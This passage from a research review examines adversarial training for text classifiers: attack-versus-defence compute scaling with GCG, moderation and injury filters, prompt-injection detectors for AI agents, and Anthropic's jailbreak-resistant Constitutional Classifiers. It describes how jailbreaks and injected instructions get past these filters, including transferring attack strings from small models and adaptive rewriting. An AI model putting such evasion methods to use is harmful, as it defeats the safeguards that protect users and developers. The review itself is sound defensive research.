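Training against GCG also protected models against BEAST, a weaker attack, about equally well at every model size. It also protected against a version of GCG with twice as many search steps. Training on random tokens was less useful, reducing GCG's success rate against small models from above 95% to below 75% and helping larger models less. Howe and colleagues suspect that small models learned a simple rule for spotting odd endings, while larger ones already relied on something more sophisticated.

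When GCG put the inserted tokens 90% of the way through the text instead of at the end, large models kept most of their protection on spam, while small ones improved more slowly or stopped improving. When the tokens came at the start, no model of any size was reliably protected. Jia and Liang's question-answering system had a similar weakness. Size seems to help against small changes to an attack, but it did not reliably protect models against dissimilar attacks. The result for tokens at the start is also weaker evidence, because the test needed so much compute that it was limited to one training run per model.

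### The offence-defence curve

To compare the two sides, Howe and colleagues took the saved copies of each classifier and estimated how much compute GCG needed per text to succeed 2% of the time. They plotted this against the compute already spent on adversarial training, with both axes on logarithmic scales. On such a plot, a straight line with slope *s* means

attack compute needed = *c* · (defence compute)^*s*

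With a slope of 1, doubling the defence compute means the attacker needs twice as much compute to maintain the same success rate. With a slope below 1, the attacker needs less than twice as much.

Suppose the slope is 0.5. If the developer uses four times as much compute for adversarial training, the attacker needs only 4^0.5 = 2 times as much to succeed as often as before. An attacker who also uses four times as much therefore has twice the compute needed, and the success rate rises above 2%. To make the attacker need ten times as much compute, the developer would have to use a hundred times as much.

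The slope was below 1 for every size of Pythia model on the spam task, so the attacker gained when both sides doubled their compute. The attacker's advantage was even larger when the attack differed from the one used in training.

A slope compares how quickly the attacker's and defender's compute grow, not how much each uses. Adversarial training can still be worthwhile at a slope of 0.5 if it needs little compute to begin with. On spam, adversarial training with 0.001% of the compute used for pretraining, the original training on general text, cut an attack's success rate against Pythia classifiers from half to less than 10%. The developer also trains the classifier once, while the attacker has to use more compute for every new text, although a spammer can reduce this by sending one successful message to many people.

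### Will very large models favour the defender?

Each curve describes a model of a fixed size, but developers can also use a larger model. On spam, the curves of larger models tended to lie higher and further to the left, so these models needed less adversarial training before an attack took a lot of compute. Howe and colleagues therefore suggest that if this trend continues, attacking a large enough model will eventually take more compute than defending it.

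Canale (2026), in *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws*, reanalysed their public data for eight Pythia models with up to 2.6 billion parameters. Canale registered the method before looking at the outcomes, which rules out choosing whichever analysis gives the most striking result. The question was how much adversarial training a classifier needs before GCG, with 128 search steps, succeeds on at most 10% of spam emails. For a model with *N* parameters, the answer grew as

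*N*^0.60

with a 95% confidence interval of 0.42 to 0.78 for the exponent. A model ten times as large therefore needs about 10^0.60 = 4 times as much defence compute. For the attacker, the same 128 steps take about ten times as much, because every step runs the larger model. Within this range of sizes, then, attack costs rise faster than defence costs, as the extrapolation requires. The exponents for the other tasks were also below 1: 0.35 for IMDB, 0.40 for passwords and 0.49 for word lengths, though the last was too uncertain for a verdict under Canale's rules.

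This advantage disappears if pretraining the larger model counts as part of the defence. In Canale's analysis, adversarial training took only 0.3% as much compute as pretraining for the smallest model and 0.03% for the largest. All Pythia models trained on the same amount of text, so pretraining a model ten times as large took ten times the compute, the same increase that the attacker faces. Pretraining compute would rise even faster if developers also used more text for larger models. A larger classifier also takes more compute to run on every ordinary text. The trend therefore helps developers who need a large model anyway much more than those who would build one just to resist attacks.

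There are also reasons to doubt the exponent. The attack's strength increased from 8 to 64 steps over the whole of training, so it rose more slowly for models trained for more rounds. By the third round, the largest Pythia model faced attacks of about 42 steps and the smallest faced attacks of about 11. Canale suspects that this slower start made small models seem to need more compute to defend than they do, which would make the exponent too low. The four smallest models all had the same number of rounds, and their exponent was 0.25, but the interval from −0.37 to 0.87 is too wide to settle the question. The exponent also appeared to rise with model size, though the trend was not statistically significant. If it rose above 1, larger models would favour the attacker.

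The result also depends on the attack used in training. After training on random tokens, no model reduced GCG's success rate to the 10% target. The lowest rates were between 15% and 35%, so Canale could not estimate an exponent.

Theory offers limited support for the idea that greater capacity makes models more robust. *Bigger Is Safer* (2026) derives this result, but for linear models. It also reports an experiment that perturbs BERT's internal vectors, which it describes as a stress test and "not a validation" of the theory.

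### Attackers can avoid the cost of a large model

Larger models take much more compute to attack only if the attack has to run them many times. Ehghaghi and colleagues tested this on Qwen2.5 models that answer requests, counting an attack as successful if the model gave a harmful answer. One attack, GCG, runs the model many times. Between the versions with 0.5 and 7 billion parameters, the compute it needed to succeed half the time rose 20-fold, and its success rate after ten steps fell from 99% to 73%. For an attack that rewrites requests with templates, the compute rose 2.8-fold and the success rate fell from 99% to 94%. The compute figures include a separate judge model of fixed size, which makes the increase for the template attack look smaller, but the success rates show the same difference.

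An attacker can also save compute by searching on a small model and using the result on a larger one. Ehghaghi and colleagues found token strings that worked on the 0.5-billion-parameter model and added them to requests for Qwen3-8B, which is 16 times its size. The strings succeeded 15% of the time, and more searching on the small model did not raise this rate much further. A 15% success rate is still well above the 2% that Howe and colleagues used for their curve, but the two figures come from different tasks, and the larger model had no adversarial training against these strings.

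Attack methods also improve as models do. Panfilov, Kassianik and colleagues (2025), in *Capability-Based Scaling Trends for LLM-Based Red-Teaming*, tested more than 600 pairs of language models, with one model writing attacks on the other. More capable models were better attackers, and success dropped sharply once the target was more capable than the attacker. A developer who moves to a better model gains an advantage over attackers who keep using an older one, but loses it when the attackers upgrade too. A curve for one fixed attack, such as GCG, can't show the effect of attackers using better models.

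### The limits of the tasks

Howe and colleagues chose classifiers because success is easy to define and even small models can do the tasks, so they could compare a wide range of model sizes. But the tasks are narrow, and the attacks all add tokens that a person would notice at once. Attacks that use synonyms or paraphrases add no suspicious string for a classifier to ignore, so the slopes and exponents may not apply to them.

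The extrapolation also depends on where the attacker inserts tokens. If an attacker moves them to the start, much of the compute already spent on adversarial training is wasted. The developer can train on that position too, but must then run another search, and the attacker can look for another change. To show that defence comes to need less compute than attack in general, the comparison would have to include the compute needed to cover all the attacks a developer expects.

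Compute is also only one measure of an attacker's effort. *Information Theoretic Adversarial Training of Large Language Models* (2026) describes a result by Fu and colleagues in which training a language model on added strings of one length protects it against strings that are quadratically longer. Doubling the length used in training would protect against strings about four times as long. This favours the defender, but an attacker can spend extra compute on choosing better strings instead of using longer ones.

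### Could cheaper training change the slope?

GCG takes a lot of compute to produce training examples. Howe and colleagues suggest that methods such as embedding-space training could shift the balance towards the defender. *Efficient LLM Adversarial Training via Low-Rank Defense and Circuit-Guided Surrogates* (He, Lin and colleagues, 2026) compares several such methods on three of the same tasks. The table gives GCG's success rate on IMDB and, in brackets, the compute for one training step in trillions of operations.

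| Training | Pythia, 1.4 billion parameters | Qwen2.5, 3 billion | Llama 3.1, 8 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 97% | 99% | 97% |
| On a pool of attacked texts | 19% (162) | 35% (331) | 58% (3,750) |
| On perturbed embeddings | 19% (32) | 35% (76) | 8% (185) |
| On perturbed middle layers | 14% (29) | 10% (66) | 2% (167) |
| He and colleagues' method | 33% (20) | 26% (39) | 15% (140) |

The second row follows the procedure of Howe and colleagues. The method in the fourth row perturbs the vectors inside the network instead of the embeddings at its input. It protected all three models best, using between 1/22 and 1/5 of the compute per step. The comparison may understate how well training on attacked texts works, since He and colleagues note that it could improve with more rounds.

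Their own method also perturbs the middle layers, but it finds the perturbation on a smaller copy of the model, made by removing a quarter of the units in some layers. It then trains only a small added component, with at most 0.02% as many parameters as the model. This saved another 30% of the compute on average, but the models were somewhat less robust. The copy has to stay close to the original. In a test on Pythia, removing half of the units instead of a quarter raised GCG's success rate from 33% to 89%. The method also left Qwen2.5 unexpectedly vulnerable to random tokens, which succeeded 38% of the time, more often than GCG.

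A more efficient training method can help the developer without changing the slope. Suppose the slope is 0.5 and a new method gives the same protection for 1/22 of the compute. With the same compute as before, the developer can do 22 times as much training, which multiplies the compute an attacker needs by √22, or about 4.7. That is a large one-off gain, but every further fourfold increase in defence compute would still only double the compute needed for an attack. For a lasting advantage, the new method's benefits would also have to diminish more slowly as training continues. He and colleagues compared the methods' compute per step and final robustness, which is enough to show that the new method needs less compute, but not whether its slope is different.

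## How does adversarial training fare in moderation and security filters?

Moderation and security filters are classifiers that block unwanted text, such as hate speech, spam or requests for dangerous information. Almost all the text they check is harmless, so even a small error rate on harmless text matters. A filter that wrongly blocks 0.5% of harmless messages blocks 5,000 out of every million. Suppose another 1,000 messages are attacks and the filter blocks 90% of them. It then blocks 5,900 messages, and about 85% of those are harmless.

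Suppose adversarial training raises the share of attacks caught to 95%, but also raises the false-alarm rate to 0.6%. The filter now catches 50 more attacks and blocks 1,000 more harmless messages. Clean accuracy has fallen by about a tenth of a percentage point, which would count as no loss in most laboratory experiments. Blocking 20 harmless messages for each extra attack caught is not worthwhile if the attacks are spam, but may be if they are requests for help with building a weapon.

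Attackers also rewrite texts that a filter blocks, which a fixed set of test attacks can't reproduce. Liu and colleagues, who built the classifier that protects AI agents from hidden instructions, also tested ten existing defences. On the AgentDojo benchmark, no fixed attack succeeded against an agent protected by the PIGuard detector. When a language model rewrote the attacks using the outcome of each attempt, 26.7% succeeded.

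### An early attempt at very high reliability

Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, studied filters for situations in which a single miss could be catastrophic. *Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability* (Ziegler, Nix and colleagues, 2022) used a harmless stand-in. A language model added a sentence to a three-sentence story excerpt, and a classifier had to reject any addition that introduced an injury to a character.

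They first trained DeBERTa on 166,210 labelled excerpts, mostly from fan fiction. They then attacked it in three rounds and trained a new classifier after each.

1. Contractors wrote injurious texts by hand, looking for ones to which the classifier gave a probability of injury below 5%. This produced 1,492 training examples.
2. GPT-3 paraphrased these texts, and the researchers kept 12,514 paraphrases that the classifier accepted as harmless.
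3. Contractors rewrote texts with the help of a tool, producing 4,904 examples. The tool highlighted the words with the largest gradients, much as A2T ranks words, and suggested replacements that would lower the classifier's score.

People labelled every example, so none inherited its label. This mattered because they judged only 46% of the handwritten texts and 21% of the paraphrases to be injurious. Keeping only the paraphrases that the classifier accepted probably favoured those that no longer described an injury, just as an attack's search favours substitutions that change the correct label.

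Without the tool, contractors needed an average of 20 minutes to find a failure in the original classifier and 44 minutes in the final one. With the tool, they needed 13 and 26 minutes. The false-alarm rate stayed at about 25%, so the classifier did not become harder to fool by rejecting more harmless text. But the contractors still found failures, and the extra 13 minutes they needed with the tool would not stop a determined attacker.

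On 100,033 new excerpts, the original and final classifiers each missed 2 of the 2,447 that described injuries, so adversarial training didn't measurably improve reliability on ordinary text. The low miss rate came largely from a very strict threshold: the final classifier rejected any text it gave more than a 0.18% probability of describing an injury. This is workable for a story generator because it can write another continuation, and judges liked the filtered stories about as much as the unfiltered ones. An email filter with the same false-alarm rate would block a quarter of harmless messages.

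Ziegler and colleagues concluded that adversarial training made the classifier more robust to attacks like those used in training, but did not eliminate failures. They also noted that random sampling is a very inefficient way to measure such low failure rates. Their best and worst classifiers differed by one missed text on the test set.

Later that year Daniel Ziegler, writing as dmz (2022), said in *Takeaways from our robust injury classifier project* that the project had fallen well short of its goal and that its first announcement had been too positive. A colleague using the tool took about 40 minutes to write a text with an unmistakable injury that the final classifier accepted. Most of the contractors' examples were borderline, because their instructions rewarded a low classifier score rather than a serious injury. The average of 26 minutes therefore mostly measures how long it took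 to find mild failures.

The retrospective also suggests that the classifier had learned to recognise signs typical of the contractors' examples. At an ordinary threshold of 50%, it accepted more than 99% of the tool-assisted texts in the validation set, although people had labelled most of them injurious. So it had barely learned to classify these texts, and its improvement depended on small differences between very low probabilities. The researchers had updated the classifier only once while collecting the tool-assisted examples, which let contractors reuse the same tricks. More frequent retraining might have forced them to find new ones.

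### Hate speech, rumours and extremist posts

Chai, Liu and colleagues (2025) tested defences for social media filters in *Adversarially Robust Detection of Harmful Online Content*, using 998 posts labelled for hate speech, 6,425 tweets labelled for rumours and 10,319 posts from an extremist forum. Their four attacks misspelled words, replaced them with synonyms, rephrased passages using a language model, or mixed several kinds of change. The table shows how often each attack succeeded against BERT on the rumour data.

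| Defence | Misspellings | Synonyms | Rephrasing | Mixed changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 56.9% | 58.3% | 43.6% | 75.0% |
| Input-space training | 50.6% | 48.7% | 39.7% | 63.4% |
| Embedding-space training | 56.3% | 57.1% | 43.6% | 72.1% |
| Rewriting and averaging | 16.0% | 16.4% | 23.3% | 31.9% |
| The same with five detectors | 12.1% | 15.2% | 15.0% | 19.7% |

An attacker can choose whichever attack works best, so Chai and colleagues judge each defence by its worst result. By this standard, input-space training reduced attackers' success rate only from 75% to 63%, and embedding-space training hardly helped.

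Their own method uses a language model to rewrite each incoming post in several ways that keep its meaning. The detector estimates how likely the original and each rewrite are to be harmful, and the filter averages these estimates. Suppose an attack has lowered the estimate for a harmful post to 0.2, but the detector gives four rewrites 0.8, 0.7, 0.9 and 0.6. The average of all five is 0.64, so a filter with a threshold of 0.5 still blocks the post.

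Chai and colleagues prove that more rewrites raise the guaranteed minimum probability of a correct answer. The proof assumes that the detector's errors on different rewrites are unrelated and that the attacked text is no harder to classify than the rewrites. Neither assumption is realistic. A detector that doesn't recognise a rumour may misjudge every version of it, and the attacker chose the attacked text's wording because the detector got it wrong.

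The full system combines rewriting, five detectors, a network that weights each estimate, and adversarial training of every part except the rewriting model. Chai and colleagues trained it on the first three attacks and tested it on new examples of those attacks and on the mixed attack, which was not in the training data.

| System | Success of attacks used in training | Success of the new attack |
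|---|---|---|
| Full system | 10.6% | 13.2% |
| Without adversarial training | 13.6% | 16.8% |

Adversarial training helped as much against the new attack as against those used in training, but the new attack was not very different because it combined kinds of edit that they also used. The gain of three to four points is also small compared with the effect of rewriting in the first experiment.

These figures don't show how many harmless posts the filter would block on a real platform, because between 12% and 44% of the texts in the three datasets were harmful, a far higher share than in most ordinary traffic. The method also takes a lot of computation. With ten rewrites per post, the filter would need to run the detector 55 times for each post, in addition to running the language model.

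### Machine-written text

Rewriting an input before classifying it helps when the correct label depends on what the text means, but fails when it depends on who wrote the text. *Attacking Only Half the Data* tested five paraphrases per document as a defence for Fast-DetectGPT, a detector of machine-written text. It measured AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen machine-written text gets a higher score than a randomly chosen human one. With the defence, AUROC fell from 0.95 to 0.81 on unaltered documents and from 0.96 to 0.77 when an attacker had already paraphrased the machine-written ones. The paraphrasing model had replaced much of the original author's style with its own.

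Developers of such detectors therefore have more reason to use adversarial training. An early example is *RADAR* (2023), which trains a detector together with a paraphraser. A language model first produces machine-written texts by completing the openings of human-written ones. The paraphraser then learns to rewrite these texts so that the detector classifies them as human-written. The detector trains on the human texts, the original machine-written texts and the paraphrases, and the two models take turns training. The setup resembles a generative adversarial network, but the goal is a better detector. It also avoids one source of label noise, because a machine paraphrase is still machine-written even if its meaning has changed.

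RADAR does well against ordinary paraphrasing, but *Adversarial Paraphrasing* (2025) found that it detected far fewer texts when a detector's scores guided the paraphrasing. Texts optimised against one detector also evaded the others in the test, so the guidance did not have to come from RADAR.

*MASH* (2026) retrained a detector against its own, stronger attack, using 1,000 human texts and 1,000 machine-written texts that the attack had rewritten. The attack's success rate fell to nearly zero in most subject areas, but the detector became less accurate on unattacked text. One likely reason is that the training set contained no unaltered machine-written texts. Including them, as RADAR does, might reduce the loss of accuracy. The near-zero rate applies only to the attack used in training.

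Duan and colleagues, who trained their detector against a language model that rewrites texts, used a more varied test. Its attacks include filling in masked words, paraphrasing whole passages and translating texts into German and back. None of these three attacks uses the detector's output, so a good result against them would not rule out the weakness found in RADAR.

### Hidden instructions in text that an agent reads

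Liu and colleagues tested their classifier against an attacker who learns from failed attempts. The classifier judges one sentence at a time, using two lists of 1,024 numbers. One represents the sentence alone, and the other measures how much the sentence changes the representation of the user's request and the whole document. Context matters because "pay the attached invoice" may be harmless if the user asked the agent to handle bills, but suspicious if they asked it to summarise a web page.

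They started both kinds of adversarial training, on changed vectors and on paraphrases, from the same classifier and the same 24,665 sentence representations. For the first kind, they changed each number in a malicious sentence's representation by up to a quarter of the average size of the numbers in that representation. They calculated these changes with one gradient step and recalculated them for every batch as the classifier changed. For the second kind, they requested the paraphrases before training, three in each of seven styles for every malicious instruction.

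The test used GPT-4o-mini as the agent. The attacker, another language model, rewrote each instruction over six rounds using the agent's responses. Besides AgentDojo, the test used a harder benchmark, AgentDyn, with longer tasks and tools that the classifier had not seen in training. In the table, α is the weight of the adversarial examples, and "tasks" is the share of tasks the agent completed without an attack.

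| Defence | AgentDojo, tasks | AgentDojo, attacks that succeed | AgentDyn, tasks | AgentDyn, attacks that succeed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 65.8% | 52.5% | 46.7% | 35.1% |
| Classifier with ordinary training | 57.6% | 8.0% | 36.7% | 8.6% |
| Changed vectors, α = 0.01 | 49.4% | 4.2% | 24.7% | 6.9% |
| Paraphrases, α = 0.01 | 50.5% | 3.8% | 26.1% | 6.5% |
| Changed vectors, α = 0.05 | 44.0% | 2.1% | 7.0% | 2.9% |
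| Paraphrases, α = 0.05 | 41.7% | 0.0% | 3.3% | 1.6% |

Adding the classifier provided most of the protection. Adversarial training roughly halved the remaining attack success rate on AgentDojo at α = 0.01, and the two kinds of adversarial training gave very similar results. Even training on changed vectors protected against attacks written in ordinary language.

False alarms cause unfinished tasks, because the filter deletes sentences that the agent needs. Even a filter that wrongly deletes only 1% of harmless sentences, independently of each other, has a 39% chance of deleting at least one from a document of 50. On AgentDyn, training on paraphrases at α = 0.05 left the agent hard to hijack, mainly because it could do almost nothing. At α = 0.1, it completed no tasks.

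When adversarial training brought the attack success rate on AgentDojo down to 0%, the share of tasks the agent completed fell from 57.6% to 41.7%. Liu and colleagues describe this loss as modest, though it is a drop of more than a quarter. The best balance between security and usefulness also depends on the application. Adversarial training reduced usefulness only slightly in banking tasks, but in tasks on the software platform GitHub it reduced usefulness greatly for a small gain in security.

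A developer can catch more attacks by lowering the threshold at which a filter blocks text, so adversarial training is worthwhile only if it works better than that. It did on AgentDyn. Lowering the threshold from 0.5 to 0.25 without adversarial training reduced the attack success rate to 6.9%, but the agent then completed only 18.3% of tasks. With paraphrase training at α = 0.01, the attack success rate was slightly lower and the agent completed 26.1% of tasks. On AgentDojo, lowering the threshold barely changed the attack success rate or the share of tasks completed.

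### Filters on language models

Anthropic uses generated attacks to train the filters that guard its language model, Claude. *Constitutional Classifiers* describes separate filters for requests and answers. To train them, Anthropic gave a language model descriptions of known attacks, had it write new ones, and added these to the translated and paraphrased training data.

The developers offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak, a single strategy that gets a model to answer most harmful questions on a subject. About 183 people spent an estimated 4,720 hours trying to get answers to ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. No submission got answers to all ten with even half the detail that an unprotected model gives. However, this prototype refused about 44% of ordinary traffic.

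A later version, aimed at chemical weapons, had more harmless categories in its training data, more kinds of rewriting, and recalibrated thresholds. It was tested only with automated attacks, many of which used techniques absent from the training data.

It blocked 95% of these held-out attempts, compared with 14% for Claude without the filters. Refusals rose by 0.38 percentage points on a sample of 5,000 ordinary conversations, and running the filters took 23.7% more computation. The paid testers never attacked this version, so the evidence from their thousands of hours of testing applies only to the prototype that refused far too much.

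The developers didn't report what the generated attacks contributed on their own. The closest evidence is an experiment in which they varied how many kinds of rewriting the training data contained. Filters trained on more kinds generally caught more attacks at the same false-alarm rate.

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes the next generation of filters. Further testing had found exchanges that seemed harmless when separate filters checked the request and the answer, but not when one filter checked both together. The new system therefore uses a single classifier that reads the answer alongside the request. This needed no new training technique, yet testers found serious weaknesses about half as often as before.

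This classifier took 50% more computation than the earlier design, so the next version used a smaller classifier to screen all traffic and passed on only suspicious exchanges. The production version replaced the smaller classifier with a linear probe, which adds almost no computation because it takes a weighted sum of numbers Claude has already produced while writing its answer. The probe passed about 5.5% of traffic to the larger classifier, and the system combined both scores for the final decision.

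In the table, a serious weakness is an attack that got answers to more than five of eight test questions, each at least half as detailed as an unprotected model's answer.

| System | Computation, relative to the earlier design | Serious weaknesses found | Attempts by testers | Ordinary traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier design | 100% | 13 | 695,000 | 0.073% |
| One classifier for the whole exchange | 150% | 2 | 226,000 | 0.038% |
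| Two stages | 27.8% | 5 | 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Production system | 3.5% | 1 | 198,000 | 0.050% |

The production system would refuse about 500 out of every million requests, compared with 440,000 for the first prototype. Real traffic can include harmful requests, so some of those refusals may be correct, and the false-alarm rate could be lower than the refusal rate.

The evidence on robustness is weaker because testers found few vulnerabilities. If the production system were as easy to break as the earlier design, testers would still have had about a 12% chance of finding no more than one vulnerability in 198,000 attempts. The systems also guarded different versions of Claude, and the payments and questions changed between tests.

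Paid testers spent about 1,700 hours on the production system without finding a universal jailbreak. They also found none for the two-stage system that produced answers as detailed as an unprotected model's. Experts outside the payment programme did find universal jailbreaks for the two-stage system, but they needed substantial effort and automated tools. One group of testers can therefore miss attacks that a more skilled group would find.

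## Why do some reviews separate this defence from attack generation?

Some reviews of adversarial text describe dozens of attacks in detail and cover adversarial training briefly or not at all, while at least one reviews only defences. Some reviewers explain their choice, but otherwise readers can only infer the reason from what the review includes.

### How the reviews divide the field

Zhang, Sheng and Alhazmi (2019), in *Generating Textual Adversarial Examples for Deep Learning Models*, set out to collect methods for generating adversarial text and gave adversarial training a short section near the end. A revised version later appeared as *Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning Models in Natural Language Processing*. *Towards a Robust Deep Neural Network in Texts* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2019) covers attacks, defences and ways to test and verify a network. *Adversarial Attacks and Defense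 on Texts* (Huq and Pervin, 2020) also covers both attacks and defences. Roth and colleagues sort attacks by their parts and do not discuss defence. *A Survey of Adversarial Defences and Robustness in NLP* (2022) gives an overview of attacks, then reviews only defences.

NIST's 2025 taxonomy lists mitigations next to the attacks they address. *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models* (2026) is an experimental paper, but its background section reviews both attacks and adversarial training. The paper also argues against studying the field in separate pieces.

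| Work | Main subject | Place of adversarial training | Reason for the choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues, 2019 | Attacks | Short section near the end | Stated: the survey is about generation |
| Wang and colleagues, 2019 | Attacks, defences, testing | One of two main defences | Stated: no earlier survey covered how to build a robust network |
| Huq and Pervin, 2020 | Attacks and defences | Half of a short defence section | Stated: earlier surveys neglected defence |
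| Roth and colleagues, 2021 | The parts of an attack | None | Inferred: training has no place in the scheme |
| *A Survey of Adversarial Defences and Robustness in NLP*, 2022 | Defences | Largest category | Stated: earlier surveys covered defence only briefly |
| *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models*, 2026 | Attacks and training for scoring models | Alongside the attacks | Stated: separate study hides shared weaknesses |

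Roth and colleagues' survey uses the word "defence" only in the titles of works it cites. They explain that, for lack of space, they cover only attacks that change individual words or characters, but they don't explain why they leave out adversarial training. The reason may be their scheme, which extends TextAttack's four-part description of an attack. That description doesn't include how often adversarial training should generate new examples or how much weight it should give them in the loss. TextAttack itself covers adversarial training as well as attacks, so using its framework didn't require them to leave out the defence.

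### What Zhang and colleagues say about their scope

Zhang and colleagues are the most explicit about this separation. In their introduction, they list adversarial training as one of the topics they cover, then say it is "not the focus of this article". They leave out papers that use examples from an existing attack to make a system more robust, and they chose preprints partly for the novelty of their methods. Under these rules, a paper that generates examples in a new way qualifies, but a careful test of how well an old attack works in training does not.

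Other remarks in the same survey fit poorly with this choice. Zhang and colleagues open their defence section by saying that the purpose of generating adversarial examples is to make models more robust, though the revised version softens this to "an essential purpose". They also note that most of the papers they review include some form of adversarial training. If robustness is the purpose, an attack's usefulness for training is one of the main things a reader needs to know, but the sections on individual attacks rarely mention it.

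Some reviews may also have separated the two because there was little research on defences. Wang and colleagues collected 47 papers on adversarial text up to November 2019. Of these, 43 were about attacks, three dealt with testing and verification, and one specialised in defence. Huq and Pervin noticed a similar imbalance a year later. These counts probably understate how much work on defence existed, because a paper that proposed an attack and then trained on its examples would count as an attack paper. They still help explain why a survey from 2019 would have a short defence section, but they can't justify one today. By 2022, *A Survey of Adversarial Defences and Robustness in NLP* listed about two dozen works under adversarial training with added data alone.

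### One failure or many inputs

A better reason, which none of these reviewers gives for dividing the field, is that attacks and defences make different kinds of claim. If *S*(*x*) is the set of permitted alterations of a text *x* with the correct label *y*, an attacker needs

*f*(*x*′) ≠ *y* for one *x*′ in *S*(*x*)

while a perfect defence needs

*f*(*x*′) = *y* for every *x*′ in *S*(*x*)

Failed attacks can't prove that a classifier is robust, however many are tried, although a single altered text that fools it proves that it is vulnerable. *A Survey of Adversarial Defences and Robustness in NLP* similarly argues, when introducing certified methods, that training examples can never cover every combination of word changes an attacker could make, because there are too many.

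Attack papers also make claims about many inputs when they report a success rate, but missed examples affect those claims differently from the claims in defence papers. Suppose a classifier labels 100 texts correctly, and some permitted alteration would fool it on 60 of them, but the search finds one for only 45. An attack paper would report a success rate of 45%, which understates how vulnerable the classifier is. If a defence paper used the same search, the 55 texts that withstood the attack would make the classifier look more robust than it is, because only 40 could withstand every permitted alteration.

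This justifies demanding stronger evidence for a defence than for an attack, but it doesn't justify reviewing defences without attacks, since the stronger evidence has to come from better attacks. According to the 2022 survey, the weaker the attack, the stronger the defence. Taken literally, this would reward researchers for testing defences against weak attacks.

### Are the measures different?

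Researchers use mostly the same measures for adversarial training and attack generation, so measurement gives reviewers little reason to separate the two. Wang and colleagues describe accuracy, error rate and change in accuracy as the usual measures of an attack, and note that researchers also use them for defences.

*A Survey of Adversarial Defences and Robustness in NLP* lists far more measures, 17 in all. Seven of them apply only to certified methods, such as the share of test inputs that are both certified and correctly classified. Another, the CLEVER score, estimates, without running any particular attack, the smallest change that could fool a classifier. Most of the others are general measures of performance, such as accuracy and F1, or come from research on attacks, such as attack success rate and the number of queries. The difference in measures is therefore a reason to treat certification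 separately, but hardly a reason to treat adversarial training separately.

Adversarial training raises the questions of how much clean accuracy the classifier loses and how much computation the training takes, both of which a test of an attack can ignore. None of the survey's 17 measures covers training time, so even a review devoted to defences can leave out information a developer would need.

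### Convincing text and useful text

Attack and training differ more clearly in what their examples must do. An attacker's text has to get past readers and any software that checks spelling or grammar, whereas a training example only has to help the classifier learn something true and fit within the developer's budget.

In both versions of their paper, Zhang and colleagues point out that people and grammar checkers easily spot invalid words and broken syntax, so examples with these flaws are unlikely to fool a real system. They first accepted such examples only in research on attack generation methods, but in the revised version they accept them only for making the attacked model more robust. The revised position is more useful because it gives unnatural text a practical purpose.

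Some evidence supports allowing oddly worded training examples. Classifiers became harder to fool when trained on sentences with one nonsensical word, or with many words replaced at random. However, only the wording should be allowed to be odd. Zhang and colleagues warn that an alteration must not change what they call the "should-be" output, the label the text ought to receive. They raise this as a problem for attacks, but it matters at least as much in training, where the classifier would learn from the wrong label.

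Roth and colleagues' advice on choosing replacement words shows how much the purpose can matter. They compare several sources of these words, including language models that predict which words fit a gap. The predictions suit the context and seldom include rare, suspicious words. But language models need a lot of memory and take longer, and an attacker can't store their suggestions for reuse because they depend on the surrounding text. Roth and colleagues conclude that the better quality usually outweighs these disadvantages.

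For training, the opposite conclusion seems more likely. Stored near-synonyms save time, and in the experiments described earlier, substitutes from a language model lowered clean accuracy and reversed the correct label more often than TextFooler's did. A developer who chose a training attack based on Roth and colleagues' conclusion could therefore choose badly. This is a strong argument for judging attacks separately for each purpose, but a single review could cover both.

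### Methods that produce no text

Adversarial training in embedding space produces no adversarial text for a review to catalogue. Zhang and colleagues describe Miyato and colleagues' embedding-space method in their defence section, but say in the revised version that they will not cover every paper that simply adopts it.

The excluded papers applied the method to new tasks, such as extracting relations between people or places from a text and identifying parts of speech. Elsewhere in the survey, Zhang and colleagues report that adversarial training improved both part-of-speech tagging and a later program that used the tags to analyse sentence structure. Such papers are repetitive in a catalogue of generation methods, but they are useful replications for someone deciding whether to use the defence, because a method that works on several tasks deserves more trust than one that has worked on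 a single task. Excluding them keeps the catalogue short but removes some of the evidence a developer would want most.

The boundary between attacks and defences is also not always clear. Zhang and colleagues describe an attack that perturbs word embeddings with the gradient step from image recognition, then rounds each result to the nearest real word. The same step counts as a defence if the model is trained directly on the unrounded results. Another method leaves the vectors unrounded but allows them to move only towards real words, so that a person can interpret the change. Zhang and colleagues treat this method as adversarial training, while *A Survey of Adversarial Defences and Robustness in NLP* puts it in a separate category for methods that control the direction of a perturbation.

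Still, this is probably the strongest reason for leaving a method out, because a review of altered text has no obvious place for a method that never alters text. The reason doesn't apply to input-space training, which uses the kind of example that these reviews collect.

### The retraining test at the end of an attack paper

Many attack papers end with a short test in which the researchers train a classifier on their own adversarial examples. A reviewer could reasonably decide that these tests are too weak to support conclusions about the defence, because researchers often generate the examples only once and then test the classifier against the same attack.

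The result can also support the paper whichever way it turns out. If the training helps, the attack is useful for making classifiers more robust, and if it doesn't, the attack looks especially strong. Huq and Pervin suggest that training had no effect in Alzantot and colleagues' test because the genetic attack varied its inputs so much. But 1,000 examples may have been too few, as the earlier comparison with other tests suggested, so the test can't distinguish a strong attack from a poor attempt at defence.

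Huq and Pervin's section on adversarial training mainly covers such tests. In one paragraph, they report that training improved robustness in five attack papers, whose methods range from spelling noise to word substitution. They give no figures and don't mention that a test against the training attack is easy to pass. They do note that HotFlip's developers used a more thorough search in testing than in training. The classifier gained some robustness but was still less accurate under attack than on ordinary text. A reader has to know how the attack searches to recognise that this test was harder than usual.

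They also predict that a classifier trained against every known attack would be trained on too little ordinary text to work properly. Later experiments don't support this as a general rule. For example, Howe and colleagues' classifiers stayed accurate on ordinary text even when trained mostly on attacked text, though they were trained against only one kind of attack at a time.

Reviewing defences separately does not solve the problem. The 2022 survey lists roughly two dozen works under adversarial training with added data, and at least seven of them also appear as attacks in Roth and colleagues' table, including TextBugger, PWWS, PSO and Jia and Liang's added sentences. For PWWS and PSO, the survey explains how the attack chooses its substitutes but gives no figure for how well training on the attack's examples protects a model. A reader could mistake these entries, which mostly describe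 attacks, for evidence that the defence works.

### The case for keeping them together

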